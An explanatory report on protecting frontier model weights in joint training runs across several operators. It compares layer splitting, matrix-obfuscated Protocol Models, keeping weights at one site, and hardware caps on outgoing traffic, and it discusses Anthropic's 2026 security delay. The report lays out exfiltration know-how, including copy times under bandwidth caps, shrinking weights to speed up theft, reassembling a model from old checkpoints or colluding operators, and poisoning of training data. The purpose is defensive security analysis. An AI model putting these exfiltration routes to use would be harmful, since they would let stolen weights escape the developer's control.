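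The lack of known thefts is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. Suppose ten operators had each held frontier models for three years without a known theft. If the risk were 9.5 percent per operator per year, they would still have a 1 in 20 chance of such a record. If only half of thefts were discovered, a 19 percent risk would give the same chance. The share discovered could be much lower, since a theft may leave no trace. Thieves also have more reason to try as models become more valuable, so a clean record from earlier years is weak evidence of safety in the next one.

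The yearly risk for five operators is 0.5 percent if *p* is 0.1 percent, and 41 percent if *p* is 10 percent. A developer can use the formula to compare plans, but not to predict a theft. If the operators are equally secure and their risks are independent, five operators are between four and five times as risky as one across this range.

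## Limiting how much of the model each operator holds

Most of the risk in the example comes from giving all five operators a full copy of the weights. A developer could instead divide the model so that no operator has all of it, or keep the weights at one trusted operator and give the others work that doesn't need them. It could also limit how fast data can leave any site that holds weights. These designs make the developer less dependent on vetting being right about every company and employee.

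### Dividing the layers among operators

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the numbers produced by the layer before it. If the model has 100 layers, the developer can give layers 1 to 20 to the first operator, layers 21 to 40 to the second, and so on. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism and often use it between machines in one building. With five operators, each training step works like this:

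1. Operator 1 runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to operator 2.
2. Operators 2 to 5 do the same in turn. Operator 5 then compares the model's predictions with the real text.
3. Operator 5 works out how to correct its own layers and tells operator 4 how the activations it sent should have differed. Operator 4 does the same for operator 3, and so on back to operator 1.
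4. Each operator updates its own layers.

The weights never leave the operator that holds them. But operators 1 and 5 both see all of the training text, because operator 1 reads it and operator 5 checks the predictions against it. If each operator held a full copy of the model instead, it would see only a fifth of the text.

To avoid leaving four sites idle while the fifth works, the developer cuts each batch into pieces and sends them through the sites one after another. With *m* pieces and five equally fast sites, each site is idle for 4 / (*m* + 4) of the time, which is half with four pieces and about 4 percent with 100. A failure at any site still stops the whole run.

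The traffic is heavy. Suppose the model has 1 trillion weights of 2 bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), and a batch has 16 million tokens. The activations that cross each boundary between operators in one step then take up

16,000,000 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.52 terabytes

About the same amount comes back. That is less than the 2 terabytes or more that each site would send at every step if it held a full copy of the model and shared uncompressed gradients.

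DiLoCo changes this comparison by letting sites with full copies synchronize less often. If they synchronize every 50 steps, with the 150-fold compression that Rahman uses as a default, each sends an average of only 0.27 gigabytes per step. Operators that divide the layers can't save up their activations, since operator 2 has nothing to work on until they arrive. Without compression, they need about 4,000 times as much traffic as DiLoCo. Compressing the activations reduces the traffic but makes training less efficient. Rahman finds it worthwhile to divide a model between sites when each site is too small to hold a big enough model. A large data center can hold one, so the developer would be accepting the extra traffic and lost efficiency for security alone.

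### Protocol Models

The most developed work on models that no participant can copy comes from Pluralis Research, which wants volunteers to train large models together and share the income. Nobody would pay for access if any volunteer could take a copy of the model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) defines a Protocol Model as one that many parties can train together but that no group of them can extract using less computing power than training it from scratch would take.

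Dividing the layers isn't enough for this, because a volunteer can leave and rejoin under new names until they have held every part. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, prevent the volunteer from fitting these parts together. Let *V* be the last set of weights in one operator's part and *U* the first set in the next operator's. The model multiplies its activations by *V* and then by *U*. The first operator picks a random matrix *T* that has an inverse and sends it to the second. The first replaces *V* with *VT*, the second replaces *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*, and both discard *T*. The model still gives the same answers because

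(*VT*)(*T*⁻¹*U*) = *VU*

The operators periodically repeat this with a new *T*, so a part copied at noon does not fit the next part copied at one o'clock. To join them, a thief needs the product of all the matrices used in between.

The method adds little overhead. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of these changes to two small open models, with up to about 1 billion weights, and the models predicted text as well as before. When a model was answering questions, making a change every 30 seconds increased the delay by about 3 percent and chip memory use by 10 percent. The changes increased training time by 1.6 percent.

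They also tested what a thief could do with mismatched parts by joining layers from different times into one model. At first, this model predicted text no better than an untrained one. Retraining it to a set level of quality took at least 60 percent of the computing power needed to reach that level from scratch. This is a strong result, but it falls short of the 2024 definition, which requires more than 100 percent. If a frontier model cost $1 billion to train, a thief with all the mismatched parts might save up to $400 million.

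It is unclear how well this would work for a consortium. Long and colleagues ran their experiments on small models, simulating the network on a single machine. They assume that most participants are honest and that any attacker controls a tiny share of the machines, but in a consortium of five operators, each would control about a fifth. The method also gives no protection if all five operators copy their parts at the same moment, because those parts fit together. It would help against a thief who breaks into one operator in March and another in September, as long as neither operator kept a record of the matrices and the thief can't find copies that date from the same moment.

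### What a split does to the risk

With full copies, a thief needs to breach any one of the five operators. If the thief needs all five parts, and each operator has an independent 2 percent chance of a breach during the year, the chance of losing the model is

0.02⁵ = 0.0000000032

or about 3 in a billion. This figure is far too optimistic, because one cause can affect all the operators at once. If there is a 0.5 percent chance of such a shared cause, the total risk can't be lower than 0.5 percent, however many parts the developer divides the model into.

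A thief may also need fewer than five parts. Together, operators 1 and 3 see everything that goes into and comes out of operator 2's layers. If they colluded, they could use that data to train a substitute for those layers. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would cost for a frontier model. The table shows the yearly risk by the number of operators the thief has to breach.

| Operators a thief has to breach | Separate breaches only | With a 0.5% shared cause |
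|---|---|---|
| Any one (full copies) | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Any two | 0.38% | 0.88% |
| Any three | 0.008% | 0.51% |
| All five | 0.0000003% | 0.50% |

Even if a thief needed only two parts, splitting the model would cut the risk by more than 90 percent. If a thief needs three, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so the developer should address that before dividing the model further.

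The most important shared cause is probably the developer, since its staff and accounts can reach all five parts. If they carry a 5 percent risk, dividing the model lowers the total risk from 14.1 percent to just over 5 percent, and no arrangement among the operators can lower it below 5 percent.

Splitting the model reverses some earlier advice. Operators that hold full copies are safer running the same well-tested software, but when each holds only a part, a single flaw in shared software could expose every part, so the developer should want different products at different sites. Spreading the operators across countries also becomes more attractive. If all five are in the United States, the US government has legal authority over every part. If each is in a different country, none of those governments can get the whole model from the operators on its own territory, though the developer's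 home government can still order the developer to hand it over.

A thief can use saved checkpoints to reassemble the model without any collusion between operators. All five operators have to save their parts at the same training step so that the run can restart after a failure, which means the saved parts fit together. If the operators keep old checkpoints, the thief can collect the parts months apart. The developer should hold the keys to all checkpoints, require the operators to delete old ones, and never store a complete checkpoint at any one operator for convenience. Deletion is as hard to verify for checkpoints as for any other data.

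If the developer keeps the finished model divided, every token of an answer has to pass through all five sites. With a delay of 10 milliseconds between sites, a 1,000-token answer would take an extra 50 seconds. Most developers would therefore put the model back together before selling access to it, and each operator that serves it would then need a full copy. The split protects the model mainly during training and testing, before anyone outside the company has used it.

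### Keeping the weights at one operator

A simpler design lets only the most trusted operator hold the weights. If that operator has a 2 percent yearly risk, the total risk falls from 9.6 percent to 2 percent, without any new technology. The difficulty is finding enough useful work for the other four operators.

Thiergart and colleagues list training, fine-tuning, inference and mechanistic interpretability (research into how a model works internally) as tasks that need direct access to the weights. Inference includes generating training data as well as answering customers' questions, so a developer that uses its newest model to generate training data needs a full copy of the model wherever that happens.

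Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, can be divided among operators so that some don't hold the model's weights. The machines that generate the attempts need the current weights, but other machines can run code the model writes, simulate a website for it to use, or check its answers against a key without having the weights.

| Work | What the operator has to hold |
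|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning the main model | Full copy |
| Writing data with the main model | Full copy |
| Making attempts in reinforcement learning | Full copy, updated often |
| Running and checking those attempts | Test programs and the model's output |
| Writing data with an older model | The older model |
| Experiments on small models | Small models and training methods |
| Collecting and cleaning data | Data |

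Suppose a developer needs 500,000 chips, 300,000 of them for work that requires the weights, and its most trusted operator has only 200,000. The developer would need a second operator with a full copy, which would raise the risk to about 4 percent, still less than half the risk with five full copies. The design is of little use to developers whose main model takes up nearly all of their machines, and they are also the most likely to need a joint run.

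The other operators could still learn the developer's training methods from experiments on small models, and stolen methods are as hard to recover as stolen weights. An operator that prepares data could also plant examples designed to make the model misbehave. Thiergart and colleagues require the developer to isolate outside data until software and human reviewers have checked it, but they acknowledge that reliably detecting such examples is an unsolved research problem.

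They also suggest ways to get more work out of the weaker sites. For example, the protected model could write high-level plans for experiments and less capable models elsewhere could carry them out, so only the plans would have to leave the protected machines.

### Capping outgoing traffic

The time a thief needs to copy a model over a network is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. For a 2-terabyte model, or 16 trillion bits:

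| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to send a full copy |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | Under 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

A thief can shorten these times by storing each weight less precisely. Cutting 16 bits per weight to 4 would make the model somewhat worse but reduce 185 days to 46. But using the whole connection will interrupt the site's normal work, and a thief who uses only a tenth of it to avoid notice needs ten times as long.

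A cap has the advantage of working even if nobody detects the theft. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce it, so that an intruder who has taken over the software can't raise the limit. They leave the limit open, because it depends on the size of the model and the attackers the developer expects.

A cap doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a disk, and managers who control the building could replace the device that enforces it. The developer could reduce the risk of replacement by owning the device and having its resident inspectors watch it. Even so, a cap protects best against remote intruders.

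The limit also has to leave room for legitimate output. A site that produces 1 million tokens per second for customers, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 4 megabytes per second. At that rate, a 2-terabyte model could be sent out in less than six days. Thiergart and colleagues say their approach assumes the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and that a developer otherwise needs other protections. To reduce the output, they suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers and sending summaries instead of raw results.

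### Why a joint run needs the same channel

A bandwidth cap that lets sites with full copies of the model exchange uncompressed gradients every 5 seconds also lets someone copy the whole model out in 5 seconds, so it gives no real protection.

DiLoCo helps, but not enough. Suppose the sites synchronize every 50 steps, or every 250 seconds, and compress their updates 150-fold. A connection just fast enough for these updates could carry a full copy of the model in

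250 seconds × 150 = 37,500 seconds

or about 10 hours. A thief who used only a tenth of the connection would need a little over four days. The size of the model makes no difference here, because a larger model needs proportionally larger updates. To make a theft take longer, the developer has to synchronize less often or compress more, and both can make training less efficient.

Dividing the layers among operators conflicts with a cap even more directly. In the earlier example, each operator's part is 0.4 terabytes, and 0.52 terabytes of activations cross each boundary in each direction at every step, so an operator's whole part could be sent out in the time of a single training step.

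These connections lead to other operators' sites, not to the open internet, so a developer can block all other destinations or set a much lower limit on traffic to them. A remote intruder would then also need a way out of the receiving site. This is worth doing, but the company running that site may be the one the developer is worried about.

Caps work best when combined with the division of roles. One trusted site can hold all the weights and receive any amount of data, because the cap applies only to outgoing data. The site sends out text, test results and experiment plans, which are all much smaller than the model.

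### Network rules in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for RAND's highest security level. They divide the developer's systems into a large internal network, with no connection to outside networks, and smaller Weight Enclaves inside it. Each enclave is a group of machines, unlike the protected part of a single machine that confidential computing creates. Only the enclaves hold the protected model. The larger network hosts less dangerous models, as well as research experiments run by AI models.

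The larger network can cover several data centers and offices. Traffic between them has to pass through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. Each enclave, however, must be in a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities may not connect directly over a network. If a transfer would exceed an enclave's limit on outgoing traffic, someone has to carry the data on encrypted disks.

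Under these rules, the five operators could not exchange gradients every few minutes, let alone every few seconds. The draft offers one speculative alternative: reinforcement learning with gradients delivered on disks once a day. Rahman also thinks reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining.

Rahman's formula gives a rough idea of what daily deliveries would cost in pretraining. For a model of 250 billion parameters, the share of computing power that remains useful when sites synchronize every *H* steps is about

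1 − 0.05 × log₁₀(*H*)

With 5-second steps, synchronizing once a day means synchronizing every 17,280 steps. The formula gives a loss of about 21 percent, compared with 9 percent for synchronizing every 50 steps. The real loss could be much larger, because this interval is far longer than those Rahman modeled. Averaging several copies also causes a separate loss. If couriers took every site's update to the developer and brought back the average, five operators would need 10 deliveries a day, or 3,650 a year.

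Thiergart and colleagues doubt that distributed training can survive these restrictions, so they ask for creative solutions and for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance connections could be safe enough. A developer aiming for SL3 or SL4 doesn't have to follow these rules, but it would face the same conflict between a useful cap and frequent updates.

### Anthropic's priorities in late 2026

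Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, recently announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies need to slow down enough to build the technology safely.

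Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had also restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring and controls.

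A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post about the essay, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the delay on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pause that was only for show. Moving 100 people is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

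Anthropic's published goals give a better idea of which designs it favors. In February 2026, the candidate projects in Anthropic's *Previous goals* included a small-scale test of working on isolated networks and a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development. By April the company had chosen the isolated networks and a method of proving which model produced an answer, but not the confidential computing study. The public version of its goals omits sensitive details, so this account may be incomplete.

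In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built its prototype and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had also begun to add some of the necessary controls to its working systems. Isolated inference is easier than an isolated joint training run because the machines send out answers rather than updates to the whole model.
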